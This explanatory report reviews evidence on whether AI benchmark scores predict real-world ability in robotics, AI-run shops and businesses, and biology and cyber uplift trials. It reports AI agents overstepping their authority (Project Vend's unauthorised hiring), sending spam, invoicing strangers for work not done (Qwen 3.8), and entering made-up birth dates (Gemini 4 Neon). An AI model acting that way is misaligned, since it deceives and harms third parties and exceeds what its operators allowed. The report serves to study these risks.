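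From July to October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 60 days. That trend can't continue for long on this test, because a score of 48% can double only once. The estimate is based on a handful of record-setting models over four months, and GPT-6 Astra graded all the attempts from video, including its own. But the improvement was large enough that a test of models from early 2026 would be a poor guide to the models available by the end of the year.

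Results can depend heavily on the details of a test. The four models that Huang and colleagues tested in simulation all scored zero on a bowl-stacking task, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rim. In Leet and colleagues' trials, each of the same four models stacked real bowls in at least 70% of attempts. If simulated and real results can differ this much on the same kind of task, a mathematics score is unlikely to predict the real result.

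Other results on real robots vary just as widely. Leet and colleagues describe one team that stopped testing GPT-6 Astra after 33 trials because its unsafe commands had damaged the hardware. Another team let the model write programs as well as give direct commands. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, though it took tens of minutes.

### Could coding skill help indirectly?

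Even if language models remain too slow or imprecise to control robots well, they might help engineers build better robot controllers. In a Substack essay, ameliakmichael suggests that models might write more realistic simulators, work out robot movements from the huge supply of ordinary video, or invent better training methods. A robotics company could then train a controller mostly in simulation, without first collecting large amounts of data from real robots. Progress could be sudden, and forecasts based on the current growth of robot data would miss it.

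This route would also solve the speed problem, since a slow language model could do its work in advance and leave a small, fast controller to run the robot. Parts of the process already work. *CaP-X* used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a small language model to write robot programs, and The Decoder reports that the model then stacked cubes with a real robot arm in 76% of attempts without further training. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 controlled a robot to produce examples for training a faster controller. But the two models could supply good examples only of tasks they could do themselves. At first, GPT-6 Astra closed a lid in two of ten attempts and Fable 5 in none.

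The main objection is that contact and friction are hard to simulate. Suppose that a gripper holds an object between two fingers. Each finger has to press with a force of at least

F = W / (2μ)

where W is the object's weight and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the two surfaces grip each other. An object weighing 2 newtons (about 200 grams) needs 2 newtons of pressure from each finger if μ is 0.5, and 4 newtons if μ is 0.25. A controller that learned in simulation to press with 3 newtons would hold the first object and drop the second. The value of μ can change when a surface is wet, dusty or worn, so even a perfectly written simulator would be wrong if it used the wrong number.

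Engineers can train a controller on a range of friction values so that it learns to handle all of them. This works well for a cube, which the robot can grip harder, but less well for a thin glass tube, where too much force is as bad as too little. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) therefore argues that larger models and datasets are not enough, and that robots need a continuing supply of physical experience.

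The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a model can infer without new measurements. A very capable model might estimate friction from a few seconds of video, or have the robot nudge an object before lifting it. Leet and colleagues saw similar behavior in the stronger models, which tried to lift a thin bowl to check whether they had gripped it. Such measurements are quick to collect for one robot and one object, but much slower to collect across all the materials and tools a general-purpose robot would encounter.

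The evidence so far gives moderate support to the indirect route. ameliakmichael concedes that coding agents had not yet greatly accelerated robotics, despite their success in related fields. In Berman and colleagues' tests, models usually did worse when they trained their own controllers than when they wrote ordinary programs, and none of the controllers could get the humanoid to stand up. But those models had only four hours and predate GPT-6 Astra. A well-funded robotics company could give newer models months, and real robots for checking the results.

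## Robots and AI agents in real workplaces

In the autumn of 2026, several general-purpose models could stack real bowls with a pair of robot arms in at least 70% of attempts. That was striking for a laboratory, but no restaurant could use a robot that failed in nearly one attempt in three. A workplace is a harder test because the robot has to work all day for a customer who could hire a person instead. Workplaces also test how well AI agents can get physical work done by paying people to do it.

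### What robots do reliably

For Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially. They counted only robots that perceive their surroundings and make their own decisions. This leaves out most industrial robots, which repeat a fixed script or have a human operator. The five grades are:

- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
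- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have most of the necessary skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

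The table gives seven of the tasks as they stood in February 2026.

| Task | Grade | Reliability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Inspecting things underwater | Production | No published figure | About 1.5 knots |
| Delivering food | Pilot | High, according to operators | About 7 km/h on wheels, faster by air |
| Sorting packages | Validated in lab | About 95% | Four times slower than a person |
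| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts, 75% for jeans | Five to ten or more times slower |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | No full attempt | – |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | No full attempt | – |

The grades are probably more trustworthy than the percentages. The package-sorting figure comes from a one-hour video by the robot's maker, and the warehouse-picking figure comes from interviews with roboticists. For underwater inspection, Rivière and Denain infer a reliability well above 99% from several years of commercial use. The fact that customers keep paying for a robot is decent evidence that it works, but it doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

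Small differences in reliability matter a lot at work. In 1,000 attempts, a robot that is 95% reliable fails 50 times, and one that is 99.9% reliable fails once. The consequences of each failure matter too. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, calls for a person when it can't handle an item, so its failures have minor consequences. Low speed is less of a problem, since a slow robot can work 20 hours a day.

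Robots can also handle a narrow version of a task long before they can handle the general version. One company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial laundry customers in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The towels were simple and uniform, and no company had yet deployed a robot for the full range of ordinary clothes. At the other extreme, the best robot for assembling furniture could only position one type of plank while a person did all the screwing.

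### Why navigation is ahead of manipulation

Robots that mainly travel have done much better than robots that handle objects. Robots deliver food, and companies have deployed thousands of driverless trucks to haul ore in remote mines. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, where signals from Earth took minutes to arrive.

Rivière and Denain attribute this to navigation being more forgiving of errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A robot crossing a room also usually doesn't have to control how hard it presses on anything, so errors in simulated friction matter less and training in simulation carries over better to the real world.

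Transfer to new objects, places and tasks is considered the main bottleneck for robots that handle things. In one demonstration, a robot unlocked a door with a key, but it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. Warehouse robots can succeed without much transfer because their owners design the building around them, whereas a household robot has to cope with whatever is in the house. Some robots have managed to transfer their skills. For example, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not been trained in.

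*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer more systematically, with 120 simulated tabletop tasks. The researchers tested five models that had learned from recordings of a real robot arm and had never trained in the simulator, so none could have memorised the scenes. The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, completed 28.0% of its attempts, but only 15.3% when given vaguer instructions for the same tasks. Most models also succeeded less often as the researchers put more objects on the table.

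Changes in lighting hardly affected π0.5 on two simple tasks. It succeeded at least 90% of the time under every lighting change, but only 60% of the time when its wrist camera was in a different position. On the most complex tasks in the full benchmark, it completed 13.5% of attempts but earned 44% of the available partial credit. It often did much of a task but failed to finish, as general-purpose models did in the tests on real robot arms.

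RoboLab also provides a rare check of simulated scores against real ones. Yang and colleagues compared their results with those from RoboArena, in which volunteers run pairs of robot models on real hardware and judge which does better. The two tests ranked four models in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. RoboArena gives only relative ratings, so the agreement doesn't show how often any of the models would succeed on a real robot. Another problem, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, is that some teams volunteered as RoboArena evaluators but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

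The lower grades in Epoch AI's review may already be out of date, because general-purpose models improved quickly on real robot arms later in 2026. That progress could have moved some tasks from "significant limits" to "validated in lab", but it doesn't show that any are ready for deployment, which requires far higher reliability than those models achieved.

Poor transfer to new settings may also limit misuse less than it limits commercial use. A company that sells household robots needs them to work in thousands of different homes, but someone who wanted a robot to do one harmful thing in one place might be able to train it for exactly that. The amount of training needed for a single task therefore also matters.

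### Household challenges and Moravec's paradox

The amount of task-specific training data a robot needs can be small. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes robots attempting household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed, such as using a key, spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and turning a sock inside out. The company further trained its existing robot model on each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of data. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task.

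Holson had chosen tasks that seemed to need abilities robots lacked, such as a sense of touch. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. So even an expert's view of which physical tasks robots can't do can turn out to be wrong within months.

The results don't show that household robots are nearly ready. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that humanoid robots still failed at roughly 88% of household tasks. This doesn't contradict the 52% figure, because the tasks and robots were different, but the gap shows how much a headline success rate depends on what the robot has practised.

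Physical Intelligence presents its work as a response to Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks that are hard for people, such as advanced mathematics, can be easy for machines, while tasks that are easy for people, such as washing dishes, can be hard for machines. This slogan is difficult to refute because people tend to mention only the examples that fit. But crossing a room is easy for people and now fairly easy for robots, and assembling furniture is difficult for both.

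A proper test would fix a list of tasks in advance, measure how difficult each one is for people and for machines, and check whether tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. Testing the proposed explanations would also help, because they lead to different predictions.

One partial explanation is that our ancestors needed to move and handle things for millions of years but never needed calculus, so physical skills feel easy to us even though they are complicated. Evolution can't fully explain the difficulty, because then the oldest skills should be the hardest to automate. Robots are most advanced at finding their way around, which is a far older skill than using tools.

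Physical Intelligence prefers an explanation based on data. Language models learn from what people write, and nobody writes down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan. If this is right, general knowledge alone will not be enough, and robot data will make a large difference. To test this, the company gave the same task training to a standard vision-language model with no earlier robot training. It completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average. Consistent with this, a general vision-language model in RoboLab trained only on the recordings of the robot arm succeeded in 3.4% of attempts.

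The first half of that prediction looks weaker than it did in 2025, because GPT-6 Astra, with some help, nearly matched a specialised robot model on one set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Larger models may be learning more about movement from ordinary text, images and video, or their developers may have added robot data.

A third explanation, based on Rivière and Denain's account of navigation, is that machines have trouble wherever a small error ruins the result. If so, inserting a plug will remain harder than crossing a room even when data is plentiful. This explanation also fits GPT-6 Astra's most common failure, a gripper that closed slightly out of place.

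If lack of data is the main cause, a maths score is weak evidence of physical skill, and forecasters should watch how much robot data developers collect. If precision matters most, a better indicator would be how accurately a model can locate objects and correct its own mistakes.

### Agents that buy, hire and sell

An AI agent can move objects without a robot by paying a person to do it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the best-known test of this. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling items such as tungsten cubes well below cost.

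The second phase used newer Claude models and gave them better tools, including a web browser and a stock system that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that Anthropic introduced the new model, tools, instructions and roles together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

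Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, which seems to have helped very little. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents ran on the same model, so they shared many of the same blind spots.

Most of the remaining mistakes were errors of judgement. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire and the wage was below the legal minimum. It also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that another employee was now chief executive. Anthropic suspects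 that training models to be helpful made them too eager to please.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in company offices. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but people still did the physical work. An agent could ask Andon Labs to place orders or refill the machines for a fee. This was a simple way for agents to hire people, though the people knew their customer was an AI agent.

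#### A shop and a café

Andon Labs then gave agents more freedom to hire. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a company card. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. In April, Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described attendants who greeted customers and restocked the shelves while Luna dealt with suppliers.

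The shop made sales but no profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found in September that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. It also quotes a worker who said, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked staff to pick it up.

Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Andon Labs legally employs all the staff, so Luna has never hired or fired anyone without the backing of a human organisation.

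A café in Stockholm had similar trouble under Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in about its first month the café took in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on one-off setup costs. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, saying that earlier orders had dropped out of it.

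Memory doesn't explain every mistake. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested using a high-speed oven until staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. A model may well answer this correctly when asked directly, so the difficulty may have been noticing that the knowledge applied, as it was for Gick and Holyoak's students. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café still had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

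Profit is the wrong measure of how dangerous these agents are. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff on LinkedIn. Someone who wanted an agent to obtain goods or recruit a helper would need it to have those skills and would not care whether the café made money. But a secret project might have neither the cooperative company that gave these agents money and a legal identity nor the staff who caught their mistakes.

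### How simulated profits compared with real ones

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the vending business, *Vending-Bench 2*, so digital scores can be compared with real results. A model starts with $500 and manages one machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and cope with late deliveries, dishonest sellers and refund demands. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of about $15,515.

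At the end of November, three newer models each invented and ran five real online businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, email and a browser. All 15 lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average result per business |
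|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | –$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | –$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | –$256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first, and the simulation seems to have predicted this, since an earlier version of the model led it. But Astra won by spending little and selling nothing, and a business that did nothing would have beaten all 15. Claude Fable 5.2 made by far the most sales, but its service for same-day funeral programmes, which brought in the most of any business ($338), also made the largest loss ($503).

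The results differed even more in level than in ranking, but the two tests were not equivalent. The simulation lasted a year and provided a vending machine with a steady stream of customers. The real businesses had 77 hours to find their own customers, all of whom came through paid advertising. Project Vend was closer to the simulation because it also had a machine and regular customers, and newer models became profitable there. A simulated score may therefore be a fair guide to performance in the same job in the real world but a poor guide to performance in a similar job.

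Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

AI agents can do harm even when they fail to make money, and a benchmark that scored only revenue would miss that harm. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, an unrestricted computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing, and most spent the majority of the time deliberately idle, but they sent 2,797 spam emails. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it switched to invoicing strangers, billing them more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately.

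How models respond to rules also affects what they can arrange. In Andon Labs' test, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and filed 21 requests for human help. Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a form. Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a birth date, and it completed tasks that the other models had passed to a person. Neon was the least successful of the three at business but the most independent, and neither a maths score nor its profits would have revealed that independence.

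### Machines that are dangerous without general skill

A low digital score, or no score at all, doesn't show that a machine is safe. The robots in Epoch AI's production grade are mostly purpose-built systems for simple tasks. An underwater inspection robot works well even though it can't prove a theorem or write a program.

Some weapons can also carry out part or all of an attack without human control, though they could not take a maths or coding test. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, decades before large language models, circles an area and dives on radar transmitters it detects, without a person choosing each target. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can lock onto a target and keep flying towards it after jamming cuts the link to the operator. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack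 without a data link, though it did not establish whether such an attack had killed anyone.

These weapons depend mostly on navigation and recognising targets, and don't have to grip or assemble anything. Commercial reliability standards are also a poor guide to their danger. A delivery company couldn't use a drone that failed on half its flights, but an armed force with many cheap drones might accept that rate. A machine in any of the three lower grades could therefore already be dangerous, even though no business would buy it.

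Narrow systems can also cause harm by accident. A driverless mining truck can kill a person it fails to detect, and the risk depends on its sensors, brakes and operating rules. Safety engineers test such machines in the conditions where they will work and do not use a language model's exam results to assess them.

Language models can also be combined with narrow systems. A model that is too slow to fly a drone can still choose the drone's destination and leave the flying to a narrow system, so testing either one alone would miss the danger of the combination.

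## Biology exams and planning trials done at a computer

A model that advises someone on laboratory work doesn't handle materials, so researchers can study much of what it contributes without a laboratory. They can give the model an exam, give people the same exam with and without its help, or ask people to write a plan and have experts grade it. These studies are far cheaper than laboratory trials, and they provide most of the evidence about AI and biological weapons.

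### What the exams ask

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed. According to SecureBio, it has 322 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with a focus on working out why an experiment went wrong. The test leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select all the true ones and no false ones.

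Virologists also took the test and scored 22.1% on average. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. In April 2025, the test's creators reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialties.

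That result doesn't mean that o3 was a better virologist than 94% of them. The virologists had little time, no partial credit and nobody to ask, and the test didn't involve running an experiment. The marking also exaggerates the gap. If a question has six statements and a test-taker judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of getting the mark is q⁶. A score of 22% then corresponds to judging 78% of statements correctly, and a score of 58% to 91%.

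Models have improved since then, as the table shows. The 2026 figures come from SecureBio, including its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and from Anthropic's system cards.

| Test-taker | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Virologists | 22.1% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |

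GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test. But small differences between models mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order.

Models that anyone can download can also get high scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them, using only the questions without images. The best scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts.

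LAB-Bench covers more of a biologist's desk work, including finding facts in papers, reading figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. For its ProtocolQA section, question writers planted errors in published laboratory procedures. The model has to choose the change that would correct the procedure (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026).

Some models nearly reached full marks on parts of LAB-Bench, so its creators wrote a harder version. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,900 tasks in which models usually have to write their own answers and often have to find the right document first. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original. The subjects were much the same, so the original scores had depended heavily on features that made the questions easier, such as multiple-choice answers. Neither version includes laboratory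 work.

### Novices with and without AI

An exam score measures what a model can do by itself, but a person has to be able to elicit that skill to use it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds took six written exams, including the VCT and LAB-Bench, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants had several leading models from 2025, including o3, for the tasks with AI and only the internet for the rest.

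Across all eight sets of tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

| Exam | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | AI alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% | 31.0% |
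| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four exams that had an expert score. But they had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question, at least three times as long as the experts, so the comparison favors the novices. The results on the written exams also depend on just ten people.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper, and suspect this removed much of AI's advantage. If so, part of AI's benefit on other tasks came from finding the right source. An error in the instructions makes this result less reliable than the others.

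### How much of a model's skill reaches the user

On most of the exams, novices would have done better to copy the model's answers. Let m be the model's accuracy, k the chance that a person ends up with the right answer when the model has it, and f the chance that the person finds the right answer when the model doesn't. Then:

person's accuracy = m · k + (1 − m) · f

On the molecular biology exam, the model scored 49.2% on its own, and novices using models scored 25.3%. If the novices corrected 5% of the model's wrong answers, they submitted only about 46% of its correct ones. This is a rough estimate, because the novices chose their own models and questions and may not have received the same answers. The result resembles what happened when language models supervised a trained robot controller and spoiled many attempts that would have succeeded.

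Most AI users (83%) tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. Users who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but AI users who said they were completely confident were right only about 45% of the time.

Some of a model's skill is therefore lost when people use it, though less may be lost if users learn when to trust the model or hand the whole task to an agent. Handing over the task works for an exam, where the answer is the final product. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the model's advice and describe what happened, so information can be lost in both directions.

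One apparent exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of the questions posted online, so this is weak evidence that the novices added anything to what the model could do alone.

### Trials in which people write plans

Writing a plan is closer to real laboratory work than answering an exam question, because one serious mistake can ruin the plan. In a trial for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience 16 hours of working time to write a complete plan for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders used a 96-point marking scheme and looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

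The biologists who used Mythos Preview earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those who had only the internet. The internet group had just six people, but the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
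| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Every plan contained at least two critical failures, so a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance of success. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 both on the VCT (57.4% to 48.3%) and in this trial. But no one could have predicted from the VCT scores that biologists' plans would still contain about four critical failures each, even with help from a model that scored more than twice as high as virologists. The model also did about as well alone as with a biologist, so these users added little.

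In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes developed a user's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in the later Mythos 5.1, whose mistakes included quantities off by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model often caught such errors, while others carried them forward. The model still helped non-specialists a great deal in a defensive exercise where teams planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the general biologists' plans from the specialists', although there were only five teams.

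*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for relying on subjective marks from a few experts, with no outside check, but agrees with the company's overall conclusion that the model probably can't replace world-leading weapons specialists.

Complete beginners have done much worse. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Half used its own model, Beam, and half used Kimi K3. Both models score at least 50% on the text-only VCT, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure uplift directly. Still, most of these novices could not turn a model's expert-level exam knowledge into a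 usable plan in five hours.

### Why the 2024 trials found so little

Two well-known trials from 2024 found almost no benefit from AI. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial in which 36 people with varied expertise planned an attack. Plans scored slightly lower with one of the two models tested and slightly higher with the other. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, OpenAI (2024) tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. GPT-4 improved the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. None of these differences was statistically significant, though trials of this size can easily miss a modest effect.

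Refusals explain only part of the contrast with the 2026 results. RAND's participants used public models and had trouble getting past their safeguards, but OpenAI provided a research version with weaker safeguards and still found little benefit. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its 2026 trials, so those results indicate how much the model could help someone who got past them. Ordinary users get less help because the public version of Claude Fable 5 passes sensitive biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

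The tasks also changed. The 2024 participants planned whole attacks, while Anthropic's biologists wrote up one published procedure, a task where a model good at summarising papers could earn many marks. Better models are still probably the main reason for the larger effect. Biologists made fewer critical mistakes with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6 on the same task, and Zhang and colleagues found large gains with models much stronger than GPT-4.

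### A comparison with cyberattacks

Cyberattacks help test whether the difficulty of physical work fully explains the gap between exam scores and real harm, because both the test and the harmful act take place on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. The 157 participants, half of whom could use AI, attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks.

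AI mostly produced small, statistically insignificant increases in the number of people who completed an attack. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and five points among people with technical experience. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most at the beginning, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to AI giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue.

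So a model's skill can fail to produce a finished result even when nobody has to handle materials. Long tasks give people many chances to get stuck, and users may not ask for the right help. If a laboratory biology trial finds little uplift, these causes may explain some of the shortfall, along with poor manual skill. Refusals also hindered AI users in the cyber trial. Half of the users met at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did needed three or more follow-up requests.

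The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with models such as o3 and GPT-5. Newer models are much better at cyber tasks. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests that included developing ways to exploit software flaws. A capable agent could also carry out a cyberattack itself, so a trial of human users may understate the danger. In biology, an agent would need a person or an automated laboratory to do the physical work.

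### From a marked plan to physical work

Exams and trials done at a computer measure knowledge and planning, and success in them can overstate what people could do in a laboratory. Anthropic notes that the procedure in its planning trial would remain difficult for experts even with a perfect plan. The graders also had no experimental results to check their marks against, so they could have missed a mistake that would make a plan fail.

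A planning trial can also understate what people could do with a model's help, because the trial ends when a written plan contains a critical failure. Someone in a laboratory could see that a step had failed, describe the result to the model and try again. Participants in Anthropic's trial received no such feedback, although the VCT suggests that models are good at troubleshooting. Brent and McKelvey warn that inadequate benchmarks can create a false sense of security, and a trial that treats every critical mistake as final could do the same. How often people recover from such mistakes depends on whether they notice them, how much material they have left and how long each attempt takes, none of which is recorded in a desk study.

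## Trials of AI-assisted novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in which novices did physical laboratory work. Unlike people writing plans at a computer, they could repeat a failed task as often as they liked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest randomised test of whether language models help novices with complex work in a biology laboratory.

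### How the trial worked

The trial had 153 participants from the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These at first included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available for about the last two weeks. The companies' filters for dangerous biology requests were off.

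Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids) and virus production, using a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up exercise in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a later task, measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA.

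Staff gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and the organisers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert.

Several features make the comparison trustworthy. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began. They counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks, so neither group could look better just because its weaker members left. They lowered the standard for virus production after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group.

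### The results by task

Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed all three core tasks. The last column of the table gives the risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
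| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

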